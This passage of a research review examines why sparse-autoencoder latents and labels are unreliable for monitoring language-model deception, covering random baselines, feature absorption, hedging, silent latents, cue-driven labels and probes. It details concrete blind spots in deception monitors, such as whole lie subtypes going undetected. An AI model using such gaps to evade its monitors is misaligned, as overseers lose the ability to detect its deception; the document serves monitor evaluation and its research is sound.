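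Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which every concept was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts, though it had missed more than half when their frequencies varied. The other three SAE types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they still explained about 67% of the variance. Unequal frequencies can't be the only reason these three types fail. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit leaves the SAE fewer other ways to rebuild the activations.

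It is unclear how much of TopK's advantage carries over to real models. The artificial concepts occurred independently, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic data, in which concepts are correlated and form hierarchies, and TopK still performed best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless call the advantage an artefact of the simple set-up, because on real activations a trained TopK dictionary scored little better than partly random ones. But scores that differ so little between trained and partly random dictionaries can't show whether TopK recovers real concepts.

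Dictionaries favour frequent concepts partly because they learn those concepts faster. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that under plain gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its concept is active. Suppose there are 16,384 concepts, and the nth most common is active 1/n as often as the most common. The slowest part of the dictionary then takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. With Adam, an optimiser used to train many SAEs, the ratio is still at least 128 in a simplified analysis.

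This part of the problem may be fixable. Vafaii and colleagues designed a training method that compensates for rarity, and on artificial data it detected the rarest quarter of concepts better than the standard SAEs they tested. On real activations from Gemma 2, the best single latent for a concept identified it with 78.9% accuracy with their method, compared with 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of data. This test doesn't single out rare concepts.

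In a small real-world example from image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to features that people had marked in photographs of birds. One rare feature was "purple underparts", and none of the four images retrieved through its matched latent showed that feature.

### Partly random dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues used three kinds of baseline to check whether the usual tests, run on real activations, can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. In the first, each latent's direction stayed fixed at a random value, while the encoder learned when to activate the latent. In the second, directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so the SAE could learn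 only thresholds and directions.

Besides explained variance, the evaluation included the label check described earlier (interpretability), a probe on the single best latent (sparse probing), and the Tokyo and Paris test (causal editing). In the headline results, the baselines scored slightly below the trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly above it on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

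No single baseline achieved all of these scores, as the results for BatchTopK at one layer of Gemma 2 show:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result came from the random directions, and the editing result came from the directions near a random start. Across two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training clearly improves a dictionary, but less than one might expect if the tests measured the discovery of real concepts.

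The baselines are also less random than they sound. With random directions, the encoder can still learn to activate a latent on the right texts, which is enough for monitoring. Steering depends on the direction itself, and this baseline did much worse at causal editing. The second baseline lets directions change during training as long as their similarity to their random start stays at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a real concept, compared with about 0.02 typically between two random directions in this model. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

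### What this means for safety concepts

The probing tasks covered professions, product types, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics, all common in web text, and none of the tests involved deception. The results therefore don't show that SAEs lack latents for deception, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. But an evaluator can't infer from good general scores that a dictionary has the latent she needs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training random baselines alongside any new type of SAE, so that readers can see how much of each score comes from learning.

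The bias towards frequent concepts is a particular concern for safety work. These SAEs were trained on web pages, where stories about lying are common but examples of a chatbot knowingly misleading a customer are probably very rare. A dictionary could easily have a latent for lying as a topic but none for the model's own deception.

If the evaluator has labeled examples, she can measure the loss. She finds the direction in x that best separates deceptive replies from honest ones, then tests that direction on new examples, once with x and once with x̂. In the illustrative case, the AUROC would fall from 0.998 to 0.61, and she would know not to rely on this dictionary for that concept. A probe on the raw activations would avoid this loss.

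## Latents that stay silent when their concept is present

A dictionary that reconstructs activations perfectly and has a latent for the right concept can still make a poor monitor, because the latent may be inactive in some cases where the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced one form of this failure, feature absorption, to the sparsity penalty.

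### Why silence lowers the training loss

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. For example, the general concept, or parent, could be "deceptive statement" and the child "lying about one's role in a game". Every lie a player tells to hide their role in a party game is a deceptive statement, but most deceptive statements have nothing to do with games.

Suppose the model represents the parent and the child by perpendicular unit vectors a and b. An ordinary lie has activation a, and a lie in a game has activation a + b. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both latents active to reconstruct a lie in a game, for a penalty of 2λ.

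Now suppose the child latent has the direction a + b instead. It can rebuild a lie in a game by itself, for a penalty of λ, as long as the parent latent stays off. The parent latent does stay off if its encoder reads the activation along a − b:

- ordinary lie: a · (a − b) = 1
- lie in a game: (a + b) · (a − b) = 1 − 1 = 0

Both dictionaries rebuild every lie exactly. The one with the silent parent has the lower penalty, so training favours it.

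Chanin and colleagues proved that the same holds for intermediate amounts of absorption. Let the parent latent read along a − δb and give the child latent the direction b + δa. The reconstruction is then perfect for any δ from 0 to 1, and the average total activation of the two latents is:

p(parent and child) · (2 − δ) + p(parent alone)

This falls steadily as δ rises, so it is lowest at full absorption (δ = 1). If 20% of lies occur in games, full absorption reduces the average per lie from 1.2 to 1.0.

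The proof covers SAEs that penalise the total size of the latent activations. BatchTopK has no such penalty, but it also absorbed a parent concept when Chanin and colleagues tested it on artificial data. It fixes the total number of active latents, so using one fewer for a concept lets it use another to reconstruct something else.

### A lie detector with a gap

Suppose an evaluator uses the parent latent to monitor for deception, and 200 of 1,000 deceptive statements are lies about roles in games. The latent's value is zero on those 200, so it misses all of them, and lowering the threshold doesn't help. Its recall across all 1,000 statements is therefore at most 80%.

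If the latent catches 95% of the other lies, its overall recall is 76%. Recall measured on a validation set without games would still be 95%, however many examples the set contained. A lack of alarms on a gaming platform would therefore be very little evidence that no lies were told there.

The evaluator is unlikely to notice the gap by reading the texts on which the latent is active, since those do contain deceptive statements. She would have to look at deceptive texts on which the latent is inactive.

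Absorption can also be partial. In another toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent concept vary:

| Parent concept | Child concept | Parent latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first row. Even with the parent absent from 5% of the child's appearances, the parent latent dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

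### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose presence they could check for every token, so they used the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. For each letter, they trained a probe on the raw activations, then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

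One latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary seemed to track words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for that particular word activated instead. The "short" latent had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent but was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction.

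Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the absorbed component to spell the word.

They turned this case into a general measure, the absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. If adding another latent to a small probe raises its F1 score by more than 0.03, that latent counts as a main one too.
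2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent although the probe on raw activations gets the letter right.
3. For each word, estimate how much the model's preference for the right letter would fall if each active latent were set to zero.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
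5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number the probe gets right.

Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. That would be a serious limitation for deception, which tends to mature in the middle-to-late layers.

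Karvonen and colleagues removed these restrictions in SAEBench. They drop the step that sets latents to zero and measure how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. When the main latents fall short of the amount in the original activation, the score is:

absorption = other latents' share / (other latents' share + main latents' share)

If the main latents contribute 0.2 and the others 0.6, the score for that word is 0.75. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly, with zeros for words that show no absorption. The score can be computed at every layer, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses the absorbed part. In the published settings, any positive contribution from another latent counts, however small, so the score probably includes some accidental overlap.

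The original test uses spelling, which is very different from deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended it to families of related concepts in GPT-2, but neither version measures how much absorption affects deception latents in a given dictionary. An evaluator could run the SAEBench calculation on her own concept if she has labelled examples that include the subtypes that matter.

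### Splitting and hedging

A general concept can also split across several latents. A Gemma Scope dictionary had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with no latent for punctuation as a whole. Splitting does less harm than absorption if the evaluator can find all the pieces and combine them. With absorption, a general latent still exists and appears complete, so the evaluator has no obvious reason to look for more.

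The specific latents can disappear as well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied when it is cheaper for an SAE to represent apples, bananas and pears by one "fruit" latent. If k of these children are present at once, and each has a distinctive part of size α, the single latent is cheaper when:

λ > α² · k / (k − 1)

Using one latent instead of k reduces the sparsity penalty by (k − 1)λ and adds kα² to the squared error. For three children with α = 0.5, the two are equal at λ = 0.375. The formula predicted the switch to a single latent to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings tested. The shared latent does not reduce the penalty when only one child is present, so this problem matters less for kinds of lies that rarely occur together.

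Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, described a fault that arises when a dictionary has too few latents. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two concepts. The second concept occurred in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The best latent for the first concept alone would ignore the second, but the trained latent included it at about a quarter of the first's weight because this lowered the average squared error. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the latent gave the second a negative weight.

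Hedging can cause false alarms. If a "deceptive statement" latent includes a quarter of the direction for "money", an honest sentence with "money" at strength 4 scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as a lie at strength 1. If the latent instead includes a negative component of another topic's direction, lies about that topic score lower and could fall below the threshold.

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
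|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Several narrow latents replace a general one | A general latent has gaps that narrower latents fill | One latent mixes correlated concepts |
| Main cause | Room for finer distinctions | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Effect on a monitor that reads one latent | Misses the cases that other pieces cover | Misses whole subtypes | False alarms and distorted scores |

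To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent should move along the new one's direction. Old latents did move this way, especially in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The effect was much smaller at 65,536 latents but never reached zero. An evaluator can't just choose a small dictionary to avoid absorption, because hedging is worse in small dictionaries.

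### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 concepts, with 11 present on average, and trained SAEs with a target of 5, 11 or 18 active latents. The SAE with a target of 11 learned the true concepts, and the one with 18 learned many of them but mixed others. In the SAE with a target of 5, every latent contained pieces of other concepts. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component for Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

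The usual scores don't reveal this problem. With only 5 active latents, the SAE that mixed concepts had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary.

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between latents rose sharply when fewer than about 200 were active, and probes on latents performed best near that point. Many published dictionaries have fewer than 100 active latents, including those Google DeepMind recommends for most users of Gemma Scope 2. Gemma Scope 2 is for different models, so the figure of 200 may not apply to it.

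Lower numbers of active latents did better on other tests. The first-letter latents were cleanest at about 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests. They also found less absorption at higher numbers. An evaluator with several dictionaries to choose from for the same layer should compare them on her own concept, since no setting was best for everything.

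### What newer designs improve

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested groups of latents. In one version, the first 128 latents have to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to 32,768. General concepts tend to end up in the early groups. If the "deceptive statement" latent is in the first group and the latent for lies in games is in a later one, the first group has to rebuild activations for lies in games without the later latent. The error would then increase if the "deceptive statement" latent stayed silent on those lies.

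*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a toy test in which the parent latent of an ordinary SAE went silent when a child was active, while a Matryoshka SAE avoided this. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but more in every other design.

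Despite this improvement, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Their early groups are more prone to feature hedging because they are in effect very small dictionaries.

Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two faults. During training, they gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAEs had low absorption and beat ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several scores, though higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations. A single set of weights can't always balance the faults for every concept, so some absorption and hedging will probably remain.

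### Latents that can steer a concept they cannot detect

A monitor relies on a latent's encoder, while steering uses its decoder direction. In the example of lies in games, the parent latent's encoder direction is a − b and its decoder direction is a. The latent doesn't activate on those lies, yet adding a to the model's activations could still make the model more deceptive in a game. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the latent would detect the same behaviour.

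*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit, tested this difference in a toy model with known concepts. The model compressed 32 concepts into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. The audit compared two TopK dictionaries, a good one with 4 latents active at a time and a degraded one with 13. For each concept, it chose the latent with the closest decoder direction, then ran the SAE on 500 activations in which only that concept was present. Of the 22 matched latents, 17 were never active in the degraded dictionary and 2 were never active in the good one, although their directions in the good one matched almost perfectly.

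The figure of 17 in 22, or 77%, is a poor estimate of how often a close match is silent. The abstract presents it as a share of latents that passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but the detailed results list only one of the 17 as passing, at 0.92. The rate for degraded dictionaries also clearly depends on the training run. When the author retrained both dictionaries under stricter controls, 18 of the 22 concepts in the degraded dictionary passed, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had silent latents. The good dictionary again had silent latents for 2 of 22 concepts.

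The good dictionary has silent latents because the toy model stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, d and −d. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, with the direction d. Since this type of SAE keeps only positive values, the latent is active for the concept at d and silent for the one at −d. The matching step ignored the sign, so the latent counted as a match for both concepts.

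Suppose a model stored "honest" along d and "deceptive" along −d. An evaluator who matched the latent to deception by its direction would have a monitor that activates only on honest statements. She could still steer with it, using a negative α. In the audit, steering in the correct direction raised the silent concept by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other concepts. Setting the latent to zero had no effect because it was already zero.

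This fault differs from absorption because it requires no parent or child latent, and better training doesn't remove it. An evaluator can easily find it by running the SAE on examples that contain the concept and counting how often the latent is active. The audit recommends separate tests for monitoring and steering, and new tests whenever someone retrains the SAE.

The paper also audits a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only 7 latents passed the match threshold, even though it had been lowered to 0.5, and 1 of the 7 was never active on the positive prompts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such silent latents runs from below 1% to about 58%. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cause may be a fault in the dictionary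 or poor estimates of the concepts' directions from so few prompts.

A single independent researcher conducted the audit, and most of its evidence comes from one small artificial model. The audit also presented each concept alone, whereas a real activation contains many at once. It shows that a latent can match a concept's direction yet never detect the concept, but its rates are weak evidence of how common this is in the dictionaries that evaluators use.

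## How latents get the wrong labels

An evaluator who searches a dictionary of latents for "deception" relies on the latents' labels. One language model writes each label and another grades it, but neither can reliably tell whether a latent tracks a concept or only the words that often appear with that concept.

### How a label gets its score

The language model that writes the label, called the explainer, usually sees the texts on which the latent is most active. The one that grades it, called the scorer, uses the label to predict the latent's activity. There are three common versions of this test:

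| Test | The scorer's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate the latent's activation on every token, for example from 0 to 10 | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent is active anywhere in a text | Accuracy or AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent is active | Accuracy or AUROC |

Paulo and colleagues found that simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The researchers recommend using more than one test, because a label that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

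All three tests have trouble with labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early version of this pipeline in July 2024, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the label "the word stop" will mark every "stop", including all the right ones. Detection could expose the error if the test included other uses of "stop", but random texts contain few of them. In EleutherAI's fuzzing tests, the scorer almost never recognised texts with the wrong tokens highlighted.

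*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a simulation test can miss a label that is too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on the year 2000, but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses the five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones, and only a text containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

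They then audited 300 labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test phrases that fit its label (its recall as a monitor for the labelled concept), and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the label (its precision). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate.

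These figures are for single neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents get significantly better label scores, but the problem with random counterexamples applies to latents too. To test whether the word "false" belongs in the label "false assurances to a customer", the scorer would need examples of honest assurances, and a handful of random web texts will rarely include any. Scores also depend heavily on the settings of the labelling pipeline, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

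### Weak activations

A latent's strongest activations are often the easiest to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels scored significantly lower on random text fragments than on a mix of random and top-activating fragments, although latents still scored better than the alternatives tested.

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a latent's top examples with labels written from a sample of all its activations. The labels from top examples were more concise and better at ruling out texts on which the latent was inactive, but they missed more of the weak activations. The labels from the broader sample covered weak activations better but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

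A label that fits a latent's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones, which matters to an evaluator who may have to set her threshold low to catch enough cases. Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 texts, and its label fits 95% of the 1,000 with the strongest activations but 30% of the other 9,000. If she flags only the top 1,000, her precision is 95%, but she catches just 950 of the 3,650 texts that fit. If she flags all 10,000, precision falls to 36.5%. Writing and grading the label on the top texts would not reveal this drop.

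### Concepts and cues

A cue is a word, phrase or style that often appears together with a concept. In the refund case, suppose the 40 texts shown to the explainer all contain false promises about money, along with cues like "already sent" and "don't worry". The labels "false assurances" and "reassuring phrases about payments" fit these texts equally well. If the latent tracks the phrases, it will be active on honest reassurances and inactive on lies that are worded differently. If only 2% of the reassurances in live conversations are false, about 98% of its alarms will be on honest ones.

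Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents that seem to track reasoning actually track cues of this kind. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on texts containing step-by-step reasoning than on general web text, and took the top-ranked latents, usually 100, as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations covering six open models, two collections of reasoning texts, several layers and three ranking methods.

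For each candidate latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of non-reasoning text. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the change in average activation divided by the standard deviation. They counted a candidate as at least weakly token-driven if the most effective of several insertion methods gave a statistically significant d of 0.2 or more.

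In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates met this standard. With the additional models and ranking methods included, the range is 43% to 96%. But a d of 0.2 is a small shift. If activations are normally distributed, a passage with the inserted tokens would score higher than one without them only 56% of the time (an AUROC of 0.56). Large shifts, with a d of at least 0.8 (an AUROC of 0.71), occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, but in only 1% to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

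Some of the effects were very large. In Gemma 3 4B, with maths problems as the reasoning texts, inserting a few tokens into unrelated text moved the supposed reasoning latents by an average d of 1.4 to 1.5, depending on the layer. Real reasoning text moved them by only about 0.9.

Ma and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to up to 20 latents per configuration that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini proposed a pattern that a latent might track, wrote non-reasoning texts with that pattern, and reworded reasoning texts to remove it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts. A reworded text counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after ten rounds or three counterexamples of each kind, whichever came first.

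None of the 248 latents examined in the main configurations, or the 126 in the others, qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. One latent was active on words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step explanations. It was also active on a text about wrapping plates before a house move, but inactive on an explanation of multiplication shortcuts that used different words.

### Why sparse coding can favour cues

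Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this result. They model an activation during reasoning as:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait". The vector g contains everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly and at random over k − 1 other directions. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for each of these directions, so that it could rebuild h perfectly. A penalty of λ on the total size of the latents' activations then shrinks each activation by λ/2, and sets any activation smaller than λ/2 to zero.

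The cue is concentrated in one latent, so it keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The varied part is divided into many small pieces, most of which can fall below the cutoff. On average, the squared strength that remains of it is at most:

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In an example with a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared strength. If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, u is 2 and the varied part keeps at most 5.4% of its squared strength. With 400 directions, it keeps less than 0.01%. A similar theorem covers TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents and so lose nearly all of the varied part when it is spread over enough directions.

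Here the penalty removes the behaviour even though the dictionary has the right directions. This differs from absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one.

The theorem assumes that only the cue stays the same across cases of reasoning. If a model also had a stable direction for "this step follows from the previous one", sparse coding would preserve it just as well as the cue. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, without describing how an SAE learns it. It therefore explains how cue latents could arise, but whether a given behaviour has its own stable direction has to be tested empirically.

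### What this means for deception labels

Ma and colleagues count a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, does not respond to typical reasoning phrases in other text, and stays active on reworded reasoning.

A latent can fall short of this standard and still be useful in a monitor. Suppose a latent stays active on 90% of reworded texts. Gemini wrote five reworded texts per round, so a full search of ten rounds would produce 50. If each text independently has a 10% chance of failing to activate the latent, the search has an 89% chance of finding at least three that fail.

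But most of the latents failed much faster than that. In the paper's figures on 153 of them, 75% of the searches finished within two rounds, after at most ten attempts of each kind. At least 30% of the attempts must therefore have succeeded, although Gemini designed them to succeed and could learn from the first round. Some of the counterexamples are debatable, since a plan for packing plates arguably involves reasoning. No experiment tested the procedure on a latent already known to be genuine, so we don't know how often it would reject one.

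The results are a reason to distrust deception labels, because texts about deception also contain cue words, such as "secretly", "pretended" and "lied". But the percentages don't apply directly to deception latents, because Ma and colleagues chose latents by comparing two collections of text, without using labels. Written reasoning is also full of stock phrases, while a good lie may be worded exactly like an honest statement. Deception latents could depend on cues more or less than reasoning latents do, and whether they are active when a model actually lies has to be tested separately.

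The paper also does not rule out that several latents together represent reasoning. If so, a probe that combines many latents might detect reasoning even if the label "reasoning" is wrong for each latent alone.

An evaluator can run both tests on the latent she plans to use. In the refund case, she could insert the latent's top tokens into honest replies and count how many trigger an alarm, then reword known lies and count how many the monitor still catches. These counts would give her a false positive rate and a recall for difficult cases, which would be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the latent is genuine.

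### Plausible labels for random models

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the dictionary but kept the trained model, whereas Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model itself in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations as usual, had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE, and graded the labels by fuzzing.

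In the larger models, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also ran trained models with a new random vector in place of every token, so that a word had no consistent representation. The scores dropped to near chance.

This control suggests why random models do so well. Even with random weights, a word produces related activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. A latent that is active on a single word is easy to describe and predict.

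A latent's label can suggest much more than its top examples support. In one random model, which had learned nothing, the top examples for a latent all contained the token "Stark", as in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the film character Tony Stark. The label described people or entities that have authority over something, so an evaluator searching for latents about power or authority would find this one.

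Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In random models, each latent's activation was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens. Trained models therefore contain more abstract latents, but the average label score doesn't show this difference. A high label score is more informative to an evaluator when the latent is active on many different tokens.

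### Labels based on a latent's effects

A label can accurately predict when a latent is active but still be wrong about what the latent does. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons they audited had a causal role in the model's use of the labelled concepts. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5.

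Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to label a latent by its effects. The cheaper one multiplies the latent's direction d by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The explainer then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in w. The other method sets the latent to a high value while the model processes random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

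Each label was graded by steering the model with its latent and with two random ones, then asking a language model which of the three sets of output matched the label. For SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the language model chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from top-activating texts, compared with 33% for guessing. The two effect-based methods reached 57% and 55%, and the best combination of methods reached about 66%. Combining methods also helped to predict which texts activate a latent, raising the success rate from about 57% to 67%.

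One latent shows how the two kinds of label can complement each other. It was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it made the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these two facts suggest a latent for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, the two kinds of label were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label was more general than the other or the two described different aspects of the latent.

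Effect-based labels can also cover latents that were never active in the sample of text and would otherwise have no label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested residual-stream latents that a public database listed as inactive, and found inputs that activated 62% of them. Anyone searching only labels written from activating texts would have missed all of these.

These methods depend on the words in the model's vocabulary, so they may describe a latent poorly if its effect is hard to put into words. Deception is especially hard because a latent that makes a model more likely to lie may not favour any particular words. The output test was also fairly noisy, and it relies on steering, which can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the label.

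### Labels for safety topics

Another approach is to build the labels around safety from the start. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and labelled 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They first paired user requests with versions that a language model had rewritten to remove the sensitive concept while keeping the rest of the wording as close as possible to the original. They kept the latents that were active on enough of the original requests and on few enough of the rewritten ones.

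This removes latents that respond only to wording shared by both versions. It can't separate a concept from the words that express it, because the rewriting removes both. Weng and colleagues examined three latents that were active on the web addresses of adult sites. One seemed to respond to explicit content, and the other two to patterns in the addresses. For one well-known site, the model confidently identified the content as adult, but all three latents were almost inactive, so a monitor based on them would have missed the site.

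The labels were only modestly accurate. With the best of three explainers, the correlation between simulated and real activity averaged 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation in a latent's activity. 80% of labels scored above 0.2, the threshold Weng and colleagues use for interpretability. They tested the causal role of only a few latents.

The collection doesn't cover deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that differ from its developers', but Weng and colleagues suggest it as a future extension. Pairs for deception would need a different design. In the refund case, both conversations could contain the reply "I sent the money yesterday", but only one would include an earlier payment record showing that the money was sent. The record in the other would show that it wasn't. If a latent's activation differed between the two replies, their wording couldn't be the cause.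 The latent might still be responding to the payment record, so the evaluator would need pairs with many other kinds of lie before she could trust the label "deception".

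## Which earlier errors probes repair and which they inherit

An evaluator who doubts the label "false assurances to a customer" can instead train a probe on chatbot replies, if she has a set marked as deceptive or honest. The examples then determine which latents or directions the probe uses. The probe avoids some faults in the dictionary and the latents' labels, but it learns any mistakes in the examples.

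### Training a probe and setting its threshold

A linear probe gives a weight to each number in the activation x and turns the weighted sum into a probability of deception:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Logistic regression fits weights w and an offset b to minimize the average loss over the examples, usually with a small penalty on large weights. If p is the probe's estimated probability that a reply is deceptive, the loss is −ln p for a reply labeled deceptive and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled honest. A reply labeled deceptive has a loss of 0.11 if the probe scores it at 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores it at 0.1. The examples the probe gets most wrong, including any that are mislabeled, therefore influence the weights most.

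A simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean activation of deceptive replies − mean activation of honest replies

The evaluator then sets the threshold using harmless replies, as with any monitor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, for example, limits the false positive rate to 1% on neutral chat data.

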